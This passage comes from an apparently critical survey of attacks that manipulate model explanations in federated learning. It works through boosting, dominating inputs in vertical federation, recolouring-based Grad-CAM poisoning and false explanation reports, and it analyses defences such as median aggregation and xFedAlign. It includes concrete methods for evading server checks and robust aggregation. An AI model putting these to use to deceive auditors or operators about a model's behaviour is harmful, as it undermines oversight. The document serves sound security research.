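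The attacker controls its own update directly, so if that update has a tenth of the weight in the average, the attacker can multiply it by ten to undo the dilution. Bhagoji and colleagues call this boosting. In their experiments, a single client used it to make the model mislabel a chosen image with near-total confidence within a few rounds.

If the server receives updates individually, it can run two checks. It can add one client's update to the current model and test the result on validation data, and compare the distances between updates. Both checks would have exposed the simple boosted attack. In a second version, the attacker alternated between steps towards the wrong label and steps that kept its update accurate and close to the honest clients' average update from the previous round. This version passed both checks in almost every round. Secure aggregation would prevent the server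 from running either check on individual clients.

**The explanation report.** In systems where clients report summaries of their attributions, an attacker can train honestly and falsify its report. The attacker needs to know the format and roughly what a believable report looks like. In the system of Wasif and colleagues, each client knows its own explanations and receives the combined one, but does not see the other clients' reports, and the server cannot recompute any of the reports. A false report does not affect the model's accuracy unless the system feeds the reports back into training, as Almohammadi's intrusion detector does.

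**The input at prediction time.** In *vertical* federated learning, the parties hold different features of the same people, whereas the clients discussed so far hold the same features for different people. For example, a bank might know a customer's income while a financial technology company knows their spending. Each party runs its own part of the model on its own features, and a coordinator combines the outputs into one prediction. Each party can therefore influence every prediction, even after training has ended.

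Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *ADI*, showed how one party can use that influence to make the other's data irrelevant. They call an input $x_A^*$ *dominating* if the joint output hardly varies when the other party's input does:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x_B}\big[f(x_A^*, x_B)\big] \le \epsilon$$

Logistic regression shows why such inputs exist. Let the predicted probability be $p = \sigma(a x_A + b x_B)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function. The gradient for the partner's feature $x_B$ is $b\,p(1-p)$, which is $0.25b$ when $p$ is 0.5. If the attacker changes $x_A$ until $p$ is 0.999, the gradient drops to about $0.001b$, and the partner's data appear to have almost no influence. The gradient of the logit would still be $b$. Such systems often pay partners according to how much their data mattered to each prediction, so the attacker has a reason to do this.

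The attacker does not need the partner's model or training data. In the main version of the attack, it colludes with a few customers whose records it knows, submits those records to the partner as ordinary cases, and observes the joint predictions. With images of handwritten digits split between two parties, 20 images submitted this way were enough to find inputs that determined the joint prediction for 95% of the partner's normal images. The coordinator receives the attacker's intermediate output but not its features, and the attacker can keep its changes within the normal variation of its own data.

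The partner's low score is correct because the partner's data do not affect the prediction at that input. The attack also forces a label of the attacker's choice, so it does not generally preserve predictions and is not attribution manipulation in the sense defined above. In principle, an attacker could choose the label that the honest input would have produced and change only the attribution scores.

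### Ten clients and one attacker

The duplicated-temperature table shows how one client in ten can control an attribution. The model is linear with weights $(w_1, w_2)$, so its gradient is also $(w_1, w_2)$. The average counts all ten clients equally. The global model has already reached $(1, 0)$, and one client wants to move it to $(0, 1)$.

On an honest record both features have the same value $x$. With label $y$ and squared error, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

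$$2\,(w_1 x + w_2 x - y)\,(x, x)$$

This always points along $(1, 1)$ or directly against it, so it has no component along $(1, -1)$ and honest training does not reverse a shift in that direction. The shift also creates no new error for honest clients to correct, because $w_1 + w_2$ stays at 1 and every prediction on real data stays the same.

The attacker has to move the weights by $(-1, 1)$, a distance of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. If the server accepts updates of any size, the attacker sends $(-10, 10)$ and finishes in one round. Suppose instead that the server clips updates, meaning that it scales any update longer than 1 down to length 1. After averaging, the attacker moves the model by at most 0.1 per round:

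| Round | Global weights |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | (1.00, 0.00) |
| 7 | (0.51, 0.49) |
| 8 | (0.43, 0.57) |
| 14 | (0.01, 0.99) |
| 15 | (0.00, 1.00) |

The ranking of the two features flips in round 8, and the attacker finishes with a shorter step in round 15. Clipping slows the attack but does not limit how far it can go. Reaching the stranger model $(-4, 5)$ would take 71 rounds.

The attacker could do much the same with training data alone. Suppose it trains to convergence on two invented records, $(1, 0)$ with label 0 and $(0, 1)$ with label 1. Only the weights $(0, 1)$ fit both. Without clipping, each round moves the model's weights a tenth of the remaining distance toward those values, and the ranking flips in round 7. The mislabelled clothing image was a harder case because honest clients' data also affected how the model classified it, whereas here their data don't affect the split between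 the two weights.

A coordinatewise median can stop the attack completely. If the nine honest clients have converged and all send $(0, 0)$, the median of each coordinate is zero whatever the malicious client sends.

Honest updates usually vary, though. Suppose the nine clients send $(s, s)$ with $s = -0.04, -0.03, \dots, 0.04$, and the attacker sends $(-0.01, 0.01)$. The median of ten values is the average of the fifth and sixth, so the model moves by $(-0.005, 0.005)$. If honest updates keep the same spread, the attacker reaches $(0, 1)$ after 200 rounds. A larger update would not speed this up, and both of the attacker's numbers are well inside the honest range. The median makes the attack much slower, but it slows the attack less when honest clients differ more from one another, as they do with non-IID data.

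The clothing experiment gives some evidence from a real network, though the attack targeted a label rather than attributions. Bhagoji and colleagues got the wrong label with confidence near 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds, even under a coordinatewise median and without boosting.

**With weight decay.** Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every training step. In this example it favours an even split, because $(0.5, 0.5)$ is the shortest pair of weights that sums to 1. It therefore helps the attacker for the first half of the journey and resists for the second half. If each honest client's training shrinks the difference between the two weights by 1% per round, the attack still takes 15 rounds. At 20% per round it stalls at about $(0.11, 0.89)$, which still ranks the features the attacker's way. (Both figures assume that the data hold the sum of the weights at 1.)

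Typical decay is far weaker than either. The settings that Wasif and colleagues used for handwritten digits give a decay of roughly 0.01% per round. Decay also makes the weights drift slowly back towards an even split after the attacker leaves, whereas without it the shift stays in the model.

Real networks are not linear, so the figure of 15 rounds is not a forecast for them. A weight change that doesn't affect predictions at one stage of training may damage them a few rounds later, so the attacker would have to keep recalculating it. Random variation in honest training can also move the weights in directions that barely affect the loss. Real features are also seldom exact duplicates. If one hospital's two temperature readings sometimes differ, its records give a gradient along $(1, -1)$, and its update has the same one-tenth share of the average as the attacker's.

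### Attacks with other aims

In ordinary poisoning, the attacker tries to make the global model inaccurate. A backdoor leaves general accuracy intact but makes the model give a chosen wrong answer on certain inputs, often ones with a trigger such as a small printed pattern. Attribution manipulation need not produce any wrong answers. Most robust aggregation rules are designed to make training converge to an accurate model, which may not prevent this manipulation, because the models $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are equally accurate.

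A prediction can also change while its explanation stays almost the same. Bhagoji and colleagues compared a model trained by ten honest clients with one trained by nine honest clients and an attacker. For one image that the attacker wanted mislabelled, they explained both models' decisions with several methods, including integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and layer-wise relevance propagation. The two models' heatmaps were almost indistinguishable, although the attacker's objective did not involve explanations. Someone looking for the poisoning in those heatmaps would probably have missed it. However, the evidence is a single image judged by eye, with no similarity score.

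A malicious client has a much harder job than the bank that disguised its loan model. An operator like the bank chooses all the weights, can adjust them after training, and may also choose the explanation software. It only has to deceive outsiders, such as auditors or customers. A client's change has to survive averaging and the other clients' later training, and the client has to deceive the operator too. A dishonest server is in the same position as the bank.

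The word "attribution" can also cause confusion, because one line of research uses it to mean credit for a client's contribution to the model, which may determine how much the client is paid. The score might be the accuracy gained by including the client's update, or a Shapley value that treats clients, rather than features, as the players. A client can inflate this score without changing which pixels or columns the model relies on.

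Gao and colleagues describe the most recent attack of this type. Their attacker generates synthetic images of classes that are rare or missing in its own data, tunes them so that training on them moves the model in the direction it is already moving, and mixes them with its real images. In nine combinations of dataset and network, the client that ranked last of ten without an attack rose to between second and seventh. Accuracy mostly stayed close to the attack-free figure, but it fell by as much as 4.4 points and rose by as much as 7.1. A filter that removes outlying updates caught the attacker in at most 2% of rounds, compared with 10% for picking a client at random.

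Two earlier attacks reached similar results. In *ACE* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker skipped most of its training, predicted the next global update from previous ones, and sent the prediction as its own. In one test, this moved the lowest-ranked of ten clients to second place. Accuracy never fell more than 1.4 points below the attack-free run, and five existing defences all did worse than random guessing at finding the attacker. In *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025), the attacker was one of five clients and had much more information. It could see the other clients' updates and some or all of the server's validation data, which let it raise its own score or lower a rival's. Raising its own score tended to improve the model, so the researchers questioned whether this should count as an attack. Lowering a rival's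 score reduced the attacker's own score even more, and repeating it over several rounds damaged the model enough that monitoring the loss alone would reveal the attack.

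## Changing the global model's attributions through training data

*Accuracy is Not Enough* (Farhin Riya and three colleagues, November 2025) appears to report the only published experiment in which tampering with training images changed a federated model's attributions. In the attack, malicious clients recolour their own photographs, keep the correct labels, train normally and send the server the resulting weights. The global model's Grad-CAM heatmaps differed greatly from those of a model trained without the attack.

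Other researchers had already changed explanations in centralised training by poisoning the data. In *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* (2020), the attacker adds a trigger pattern to some training images and pairs each of these images with a false heatmap. One term in the training loss keeps heatmaps unchanged on clean images, and another alters them on images with the trigger. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) mentions a data-poisoning attack on partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction varies with one feature. Riya's attackers have less control than the 2020 attacker because they change neither the loss nor the labels.

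### Choosing the recolouring

For each image $x$, the malicious client looks for the recolouring $T_\theta$ that solves

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathrm{SSIM}\big(\mathrm{CAM}(x),\, \mathrm{CAM}(T_\theta(x))\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(T_\theta(x)) = f(x)$$

$\mathrm{CAM}(x)$ is the Grad-CAM heatmap and $f(x)$ is the class the model predicts. A recolouring can shift the hue of the image, rescale its red, green and blue channels, and change its brightness and contrast. In each round, the client does the following:

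1. It receives the current global model from the server.
2. It computes the predicted class and the heatmap for each of its images.
3. It tries a range of recolourings on the image and discards those that change the predicted class. From the rest, it keeps the one whose heatmap least resembles the original.
4. It trains on the recoloured images with their original labels and returns its weights.

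In step 3, the client optimises the image while keeping the model fixed. It never estimates how training on that image will change the model, which is what the attacker cares about. Heo's team put the heatmap in the training loss, so each training step pushed the model towards the heatmaps they wanted. Riya's attacker instead picks images that disturb the current model's heatmaps and relies on training to disturb the heatmaps for ordinary images too.

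The team argues that this should work because Grad-CAM uses the colour contrast between an object and its background, which the recolouring reduces. But the search does not measure contrast, and it applies each recolouring to the whole image. Multiplying a colour channel by a number below 1 shrinks the gap between object and background in that channel, while a number above 1 widens it. The search accepts either if it lowers the SSIM. The explanation may be right, but the experiments do not test it separately.

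### Recoloured images on a fixed model

Riya and colleagues first tried the recolouring without federation on four datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes), Animals-10 (28,000 photographs of ten kinds of animal) and Fire (about 3,000 outdoor photographs, with or without a fire). They trained MobileNet, a compact image network, on unaltered images and compared its heatmaps for original and recoloured test images. The average SSIM was 0.501 on CIFAR-100, 0.491 on CIFAR-10, 0.482 on Animals-10 and 0.431 on Fire.

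Every recoloured image kept its predicted class because step 3 discards any recolouring that changes it. The team lists this as 100% accuracy, but the predictions may still be wrong, since step 3 compares them with the model's original prediction, not the true label.

Combining the colour changes worked better than using any one alone. On CIFAR-10, the team counted 100% of images as successes with the combination, compared with 60% for hue shifts, 83% for channel rescaling and 52% for brightness and contrast. People could see many of the changes. Most had a colour difference of up to about 8 on the CIEDE2000 scale, where about 1 is barely noticeable. Visibility matters little in a federation because the server never sees the clients' images.

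These results are good evidence that recolouring an image can change its heatmap without changing the predicted class. Each comparison used the same model, so the difference must come from the image. But users of the global model will want explanations of ordinary images, and the attack has to change the model to alter those explanations.

### Results inside the federation

For the federated runs, the team started from a clean model and made 10%, 30% or 50% of the clients malicious. The server combined updates with FedAvg. After 20 and 50 rounds, the team compared heatmaps from the clean and poisoned models using SSIM and "peak overlap", a form of top-k overlap. These were the results at round 50:

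| Dataset | Accuracy with no attack | SSIM at 10% / 30% / 50% malicious | Peak overlap at 10% / 30% / 50% malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.2% | 0.630 / 0.389 / 0.317 | 66.3% / 41.2% / 35.5% |
| Animals-10 | 90.3% | 0.633 / 0.423 / 0.350 | 69.8% / 47.5% / 39.6% |
| Fire | 92.1% | 0.651 / 0.429 / 0.351 | 70.9% / 49.8% / 41.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.8% | 0.582 / 0.403 / 0.408 | 61.2% / 41.4% / 40.7% |

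The differences were smaller at round 20. On CIFAR-10, for example, SSIM was 0.745, 0.611 and 0.552 at the three levels of attack. Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights the cells of each grid separately, gave slightly lower scores throughout. On CIFAR-100, raising the share of malicious clients from 30% to 50% made almost no difference by round 50.

Riya and colleagues used two networks pretrained on ImageNet, MobileNet and the larger DenseNet121. They do not say which network produced the figures in the table, how many clients took part, how they divided the data, or what value of $k$ they used for peak overlap.

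The team suggests that explanations lose much of their value when SSIM is below 0.4 and peak overlap is below about 50%. Only four of the 24 attacked Grad-CAM results meet both conditions: CIFAR-10 with 30% and 50% malicious clients, and Animals-10 and Fire with 50%, all at round 50. Under the threat model, only a small fraction of clients are malicious, so the runs with 10% malicious clients are the most relevant. None of those runs meets both conditions, and they had the mildest effects. The paper's most striking heatmaps, with an average SSIM below 0.10, come from a federation in which more than 80% of the clients were malicious.

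### Accuracy, overlap and growth

The abstract states that the attack keeps classification accuracy above 96% on every dataset. The figure refers to what the team calls prediction fidelity, which measures whether predictions agree with each other, not whether they are correct. It cannot be ordinary accuracy, because even the unattacked federated models scored between 61.8% and 92.1% at round 50. Prediction fidelity was above 96% in only 8 of the 24 attacked runs, and it fell as low as 92.1% on CIFAR-100.

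The paper also defines prediction fidelity in two ways. In the main text, it is the share of test images for which the clean model predicts the same class before and after recolouring, which does not measure the poisoned model. In the caption to the results, it is agreement with the predictions of a model trained without an attack. The second definition would be much more useful, because two models that agree on 98.6% of images can differ in accuracy by at most 1.4 points. The poisoned CIFAR-10 model with 50% malicious clients would then have an accuracy between 68.8% and 71.6%. The team does not report the poisoned models' test accuracy directly, so the support for the claim that the attack preserves accuracy depends on which definition they used.

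The abstract understates the effect on the heatmaps. It describes a reduction in peak overlap of up to 35%, but in the results the overlap falls from 100% to as low as 35.5%, a reduction of about 65 percentage points.

Riya and colleagues also write that the change in the heatmaps grows roughly in proportion to both the number of rounds and the share of malicious clients. If that were so, tripling the attackers would triple $1 - \mathrm{SSIM}$, and going from 20 to 50 rounds would multiply it by 2.5. The CIFAR-10 results grow much more slowly. The predictions below start from the measured value for 10% malicious clients at round 20:

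| Malicious clients | Round 20, measured | Round 20, predicted | Round 50, measured | Round 50, predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.370 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.389 | 0.77 | 0.611 | 1.91 |
| 50% | 0.448 | 1.28 | 0.683 | 3.19 |

The last prediction is impossible because SSIM cannot go below $-1$, so $1 - \mathrm{SSIM}$ cannot exceed 2. In the measured results, five times as many attackers produced less than twice the change. If the attack caused all of that change, the first few malicious clients would account for most of it. However, some of the change might have happened without any malicious clients.

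### How much would the heatmaps have changed anyway?

For every run without malicious clients, the paper reports an SSIM of exactly 1.000, a standard deviation of 0.000 and a peak overlap of 100%. Comparing a model with itself would give identical heatmaps, but two separate training runs would be very unlikely to, because the server picks clients at random and each client shuffles its data. In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, Young, Booth and colleagues (2019) got an SSIM of exactly 1 when they ran Grad-CAM twice on the same model and image.

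Prediction fidelity in the same clean runs, which was 94.2% at round 20 on CIFAR-10, makes this reading more likely. A model compared with itself on the same images would score 100%, so the fidelity and SSIM figures must come from different comparisons.

The results therefore lack a baseline for ordinary variation between training runs, which can be large. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) reports a Grad-CAM SSIM below 0.5 between two separately trained, unattacked chest X-ray models, though it was above 0.5 on a second dataset. An SSIM of 0.63 with 10% malicious clients might be due mostly to the attack, or hardly at all. Running the unattacked federation twice, with different random choices of clients, would have supplied this baseline.

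The slow growth in the last table would be consistent with a substantial baseline change even without attackers. Extending a straight line through the three attacked CIFAR-10 results to zero attackers gives a change of about 0.22 at round 20 and 0.32 at round 50. This is only suggestive, because an attack whose effect levels off as more clients join it would produce the same pattern.

It is also unclear which models the team compared. The caption describes a comparison between clean and poisoned models, but the formula in the main text compares the model at round $t$ with the model at the start of training. Training changes heatmaps even without an attack, and the unattacked CIFAR-10 model was still improving between rounds 20 and 50, from 64.7% to 70.2%. If the figures follow the formula, some of the damage that appears to accumulate is the effect of ordinary training.

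The best evidence for a real effect is that SSIM fell with each increase in the share of malicious clients, in all four datasets and at both time points, apart from the one levelling-off on CIFAR-100. Ordinary variation should not depend on how many clients are malicious. On CIFAR-10 at round 50, SSIM was 0.630 with 10% malicious clients and 0.317 with 50%. The recoloured data probably caused much of that difference, although the paper does not report repeated runs. The malicious clients also replaced all their original images with recoloured ones, so in the 50% runs only half of the clients still trained on unaltered photographs.

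### Was the optimised recolouring necessary?

The search in step 3 may have contributed little to the change in the heatmaps, even if the recoloured data caused it. Riya and colleagues compared their method with random recolouring, but apparently only by feeding recoloured images to a trained model. In that test, random changes strong enough to bring SSIM below 0.6 made the model much less accurate, whereas the optimised changes kept its predictions the same.

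This comparison does not apply to training. A client that recolours its images at random still attaches the correct labels, so an image the current model gets wrong can still be good training data. Engineers often use this kind of *data augmentation* so that a model works better with different cameras and lighting. It can also affect explanations. *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation* (2023) cites a finding by Won and colleagues that augmentation during training affects how interpretable a model is, and *An approach based on class activation maps* (2025) uses Grad-CAM to study how augmentation affects image classifiers.

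A proper control would have the same number of clients recolour their images at random during federated training. If the heatmaps changed just as much, the optimisation would be unnecessary, and an honest client with a badly calibrated camera might cause the same change by accident. The server could not then infer malice from the change. *Accuracy is Not Enough* refers readers to a supplementary file for its extended evaluation, but the paper's public record lists no such file, and the main text does not include this control.

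### Did the model learn to use different evidence?

Correctly labelled, recoloured images could also change what a model relies on, in which case the new heatmaps would be accurate. Suppose a fire detector computes a score from two features, colour and shape:

$$f = w_1 \cdot \text{colour} + w_2 \cdot \text{shape}$$

In unaltered photographs, colour and shape are both 1 when there is a fire and $-1$ when there is not, and the model should output the same number. Weights of $(0.5, 0.5)$ on colour and shape fit these photographs perfectly. A malicious client then turns a picture of a fire grey, so that colour is 0 and shape is still 1. The model's score drops to 0.5 but stays positive, so the predicted class is unchanged and the image passes the test in step 3. The image is still labelled 1, so the only weights that fit both the unaltered and the grey photographs are $(0, 1)$.

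The gradient for colour has gone from 0.5 to 0 because the new model ignores colour. The model has also become better at recognising fires in grey photographs. This still counts as attribution manipulation, but the new attribution describes the model accurately.

Something similar may have happened to Riya's networks. One could check by testing whether the poisoned models handle recoloured photographs better than the clean ones do, or by repeating Heo's deletion test with the old and new heatmaps. The main text reports neither test, so the experiment is evidence that the heatmaps changed, but not that they became false.

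SSIM and peak overlap compare a heatmap with the clean model's heatmap, not with the outline of the animal or fire in the photograph, so they do not measure where the heatmaps moved. A heatmap could change a good deal and still lie on the object, particularly when the object fills most of the picture. The claim that attention shifts away from meaningful regions therefore rests on the example images in the paper.

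The attacker also cannot control where the heatmap moves, because the search selects only for dissimilarity. If a fire detector's heatmaps moved from the flames to the sky, its operator would probably trust it less. This attack would suit somebody who wants to discredit a sound model or make its explanations useless. Hiding a model's reliance on gender, as the bank did, would require steering the attributions towards features that look innocent.

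### Robust aggregation

Riya and colleagues also tried replacing plain averaging with a median, a trimmed mean and FLTrust. In FLTrust, the server trains on its own small trusted dataset and gives more weight to client updates that point in a similar direction to its own update.

| Aggregation rule | Peak overlap | SSIM | Prediction agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 41.3% | 0.551 | 98.4% |
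| FLTrust | 57.7% | 0.659 | 98.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 58.2% | 0.667 | 97.9% |
| Median | 59.0% | 0.671 | 97.7% |

All three rules reduced the change in the heatmaps, but much of it remained. The team calls the figures in the last column "accuracy", but 98.4% is higher than the accuracy of any unattacked federated model, so the figures presumably measure prediction agreement again.

We can't tell how much the rules helped, because the paper does not give the dataset, the number of rounds or the share of malicious clients behind these figures. The FedAvg overlap of 41.3% matches that of the Fire run with 50% malicious clients at round 50, but that run's SSIM was 0.351, not 0.551. If 0.551 is a typo, the rules nearly doubled the SSIM. If half of the clients were malicious, the test was also very hard, since the median and trimmed mean are designed for federations in which most clients are honest.

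Like the main results, this comparison lacks an unattacked baseline. A model trained with a median would differ somewhat from one trained with FedAvg even if every client were honest. Without an unattacked run for each aggregation rule, one cannot tell how much of the remaining difference comes from the attack.

The team argues that malicious updates look benign because the attack preserves accuracy and the size of the gradients. That is plausible, but the paper gives no measurements of the updates. The improvement under all three rules suggests that the malicious updates were at least somewhat unusual.

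The conclusion adds data augmentation to the list of defences that the attack evades. This claim is based mostly on a checklist of properties. The team does not expect augmentation to protect explanations because it is not designed to. A direct test would be worthwhile, because honest clients that routinely varied their colours would already be training the model on images like the attacker's. The team left out adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately perturbed inputs, reasoning that it relies on changed labels. Standard adversarial training keeps the true labels, so this is not a good reason to exclude it.

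### Other attribution methods and other networks

The search uses Grad-CAM, but other attributions changed too. Riya and colleagues report SSIM scores of 0.22 for the input gradient, 0.51 for integrated gradients and 0.32 for DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's internal activations with those for a reference input. They present these scores as examples, not dataset averages.

The scores are less alarming than they look. If they compare a clean model with a poisoned one, they need a baseline, because pixel-level attributions vary a lot between models even without an attack. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2024) reports even lower scores, 0.16 for the input gradient and 0.27 for integrated gradients, between two unattacked networks trained on separate halves of a set of ImageNet photographs. If the scores instead compare an original image with a recoloured one,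 some of the change in integrated gradients is automatic, because the formula includes the pixel values.

The attack transferred poorly between networks. When the team used images recoloured with one network, such as MobileNet, on another, such as DenseNet121, heatmap similarity still fell but so did accuracy. The recolourings had kept the first network's predictions the same but were not guaranteed to do so for the second.

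This is only a weak protection in ordinary FedAvg, because the attacker can run its search on the global model itself. The protection could be stronger where the final model's architecture differs from that of the clients' models, as in the lung-cancer federation of four Chinese hospitals. An attacker there would have to guess how a network it never receives will respond.

### Related federated attacks

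No other team appears to have published a replication. Most research on malicious clients still measures damage to predictions, even when the models are meant to be interpretable. In *Security Threats to Explainable Classifiers in Federated Learning*, Daole, Ducange and colleagues (2025) attacked federated classifiers built from readable if-then rules, but they assessed the effect on the global model's performance, not on the rules.

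Some newer attacks have aims other than making a model inaccurate. *Temperature Scaling Attack Disrupting Model Confidence in Federated Learning* (2026) targets a model's confidence in its predictions. Overconfidence can suppress safeguards that depend on the model's uncertainty, while underconfidence can trigger needless checks. Gao and colleagues, whose attack raises a client's contribution score, observe that most federated defences assume the attacker wants to degrade performance. The attack most similar to Riya's is by Wasif and colleagues. It also targets feature attributions, but it falsifies the explanation reports that clients send to the server.

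## False explanation reports and the attempt to average them out

A client can send a false explanation report without changing the model. A hospital could train honestly on its lung scans, notice that the model relies on a scanner label in the corner of the image, and report that the model relies on the tumour. The server has no scans to check the report against. Checking the model's accuracy cannot reveal the lie either, unless reports feed back into training.

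A client can report a false explanation without changing the model only where the two are separate. If the shared model is simple enough for people to read its weights as the explanation, a client has to change the weights to change the explanation. Most systems don't work that way. In *Explainable AI Approaches in Federated Learning*, a 2026 review of 26 studies, Tunduny found that researchers preferred post hoc methods, which explain a model after training it.

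Some systems also give clients a reason to lie. Atmoko, Pramono and colleagues (2026), in *FedXChain*, describe a federation that scores how far it trusts each client, partly from the client's own SHAP report:

$$T_i = 0.5\,\mathrm{Acc}_i + 0.3\,e^{-D_i} + 0.2\,\mathrm{Consistency}_i$$

Here $D_i$ measures how far client $i$'s report is from the combined report of all clients, and is 0 if they match. For logistic regression on breast tissue data, $D$ averaged 0.577, so the middle term contributes about 0.17 out of a possible 0.30. A client that reported its best guess at the consensus would get close to the full 0.30. Because the server gives trusted clients more weight in the global model, this false report would also increase the client's influence over the model, while an honest clinic with unusual patients would lose some.

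FedXChain also stores a digital fingerprint of each round on a blockchain. Members can use it to check that nobody has altered the log, but the log accepts false reports as readily as true ones. The team did not test the system with clients that send false reports. *XAI-Driven Client Selection for Federated Learning in Scalable 6G Network Slicing* (2025) goes further and uses attributions to choose which clients train at all.

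### How xFedAlign combines reports

The system of Wasif and colleagues, xFedAlign, is the main attempt to make such reports robust. The server combines them into a shared reference, the *Global Explanation Prior*, and each client adjusts its own explanations towards it. The method can group features together, but on MNIST each of the 784 pixels counts separately. One round goes like this:

1. The server sends each client the model weights and the current prior $\Pi$, which holds one list of pixel scores for each digit.
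2. The client trains the model on its own data for one pass, as in FedAvg.
3. Every second round, the client also fits a *surrogate*, a small linear network that imitates the main model's predicted probabilities on the client's data.
4. The client computes integrated gradients on the surrogate, drops the signs and rescales the scores to sum to 1. It averages them into one list per digit, keeps the 128 highest scores and sets the rest to zero.
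5. It shrinks the list if its length exceeds 5, rounds the scores to 8 bits and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.
6. It adjusts the surrogate to bring its own explanations closer to the prior, then sends its weights and its report.
7. The server averages the weights. For the reports it takes the coordinatewise median and rescales the result to sum to 1, which gives the next prior.

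Step 6 uses a penalty based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between two lists of scores that each sum to 1:

$$\beta \sum_c \mathrm{JSD}\big(E_i^{(c)} \,\|\, \Pi^{(c)}\big), \qquad \mathrm{JSD}(P\|Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_j P_j \ln\frac{P_j}{M_j} + \tfrac12 \sum_j Q_j \ln\frac{Q_j}{M_j}$$

Here $E_i^{(c)}$ is client $i$'s own list for digit $c$, $M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull (0.2 in the main experiments). The divergence is 0 for identical lists and $\ln 2$, about 0.69, for lists that share no features. Because the penalty changes only the surrogate, xFedAlign's accuracy on MNIST matches plain FedAvg's, at 98.6% for an even split and 93.0% for a very uneven one.

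The shortening in step 5 has no effect on an honest client, because scores that are at least zero and sum to at most 1 have a length of at most 1, which is below the limit of 5. A dishonest client can skip the step, because each client does its own shortening.

To measure how much clients disagree, the team defines an *Explanation Drift Index*:

$$\mathrm{EDI} = \frac{1}{KC}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \mathrm{JSD}\big(E_i^{(c)} \,\|\, R^{(c)}\big)$$

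$K$ is the number of clients, $C$ is the number of classes, and $R^{(c)}$ is a reference explanation for class $c$. For example, if a client splits its scores 80/20 between two features and the reference splits them 50/50, the result is about 0.05.

On the uneven MNIST split, with no attack, the index was 0.076 for xFedAlign and 0.110 when clients explained the model separately and shared nothing. The comparison is not quite fair, because the reference differs between methods. For xFedAlign it is the prior, which the clients have just moved towards, and for the separate explanations it is the clients' average.

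In Wasif and colleagues' own results, switching off the penalty raised the index from 0.084 to 0.093, while removing the noise raised it to 0.133. By these figures, the penalty accounts for a small part of the consistency, though they call it the main driver.

The index could also stay low during an attack, if liars moved the prior and the honest clients followed.

### The poisoning test

In a lay summary for the ICML 2026 conference, Wasif and colleagues say xFedAlign resists attacks that try to manipulate explanations. The evidence is a test on MNIST with eight clients, 15 rounds and five random seeds. Malicious clients exaggerated the scores of certain target pixels, regardless of their data. The team measured the share of the 128 top-ranked pixels that changed.

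They compared xFedAlign with four other methods:

- **FedAvg**, with an explainer applied only for evaluation.
- **Local-XAI**, in which clients explain the model separately.
- **FedAttr-Agg**, in which the server takes the plain mean of the reports.
- **Fed-XAI**, a simple model whose weights serve as the explanation.

The number of changed pixels is in brackets:

| Malicious clients | FedAvg, Local-XAI, FedAttr-Agg | Fed-XAI | xFedAlign |
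| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.008 (1) | 0.016 (2) | 0 |
| 20% | 0.383 (49) | 0.383 (49) | 0.016 (2) |
| 30% | 0.383 (49) | 0.383 (49) | 0.211 (27) |
| 40% | 0.383 (49) | 0.383 (49) | 0.383 (49) |

The paper's headline figures, a change of 0.122 for xFedAlign and 0.231 for the main baselines, are the averages of the columns above. For xFedAlign, $(0 + 0 + 0.016 + 0.211 + 0.383)/5 = 0.122$. xFedAlign prevented nearly all of the damage at 20%, a little under half at 30% and none at 40%. It halved the damage only on average, not at any single level.

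The second headline result, for uneven client data, is 0.163 against 0.233, a smaller advantage than with even data. The paper describes its results by attack level as pooled over the even and uneven splits, but their averages exactly match the headline result for the even split. The table above therefore probably covers only the even split, which is the easier case.

It is also unclear how many clients lied, because 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of eight clients is 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.2, and the paper does not specify how these were rounded. Rounding to the nearest whole number would give two liars at both 20% and 30%, yet xFedAlign's results at those levels are far apart. Rounding down would give no liars at 10%, where the baselines had already changed. Rounding up fits best and gives one, two, three and four liars. If so, half of the clients lied in the "40%" run, which is more than any median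 can withstand.

### Why always 49?

The figure of 0.383 corresponds to 49 of 128 pixels and is the same for every method. A plain mean, a median and the weights of a linear model are unlikely to fail by the same amount by coincidence. The most likely explanation is that the attackers promoted 49 target pixels, perhaps a 7-by-7 square, none of which was in the original top 128. Once all 49 are in the top 128, they have displaced 49 others, and a stronger attack cannot raise the figure.

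The 0.383 probably reflects the number of targets the attackers chose. It means the attack succeeded completely, but it does not measure how much more damage was possible. With 128 targets, the same attack might have replaced the whole list.

Every entry in the table is also a whole number of pixels. That is odd for averages over five runs, especially since the reported standard deviations are above zero, so the runs differed.

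The baselines raise a bigger problem. FedAvg and Local-XAI collect no reports, so clients have no way to submit a false one. In Local-XAI, a lying client could falsify only its own explanation. With two lying clients among eight, at most a quarter of the explanations could change, and the average change could not exceed 0.25, but the paper reports 0.383.

The threat model also allows attackers to poison their training data, which could change everybody's attributions through the model. That would explain why FedAvg, Local-XAI and FedAttr-Agg had identical results, since all three use integrated gradients to explain the same kind of FedAvg model. But xFedAlign trains its main model in the same way, and taking a median of the reports doesn't protect that model. Either the baselines faced a different attack from xFedAlign, or somebody applied the same artificial distortion to every method's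 scores. In both cases the test supports a narrower claim than the headline, which is that a median withstood false reports from two clients in eight much better than a mean would be expected to, on one easy dataset.

### What a median can guarantee

The paper also offers a theoretical argument that explanations converge. It assumes that if clients change their reports from $u_i$ to $v_i$, the combined result moves by no more than the average change:

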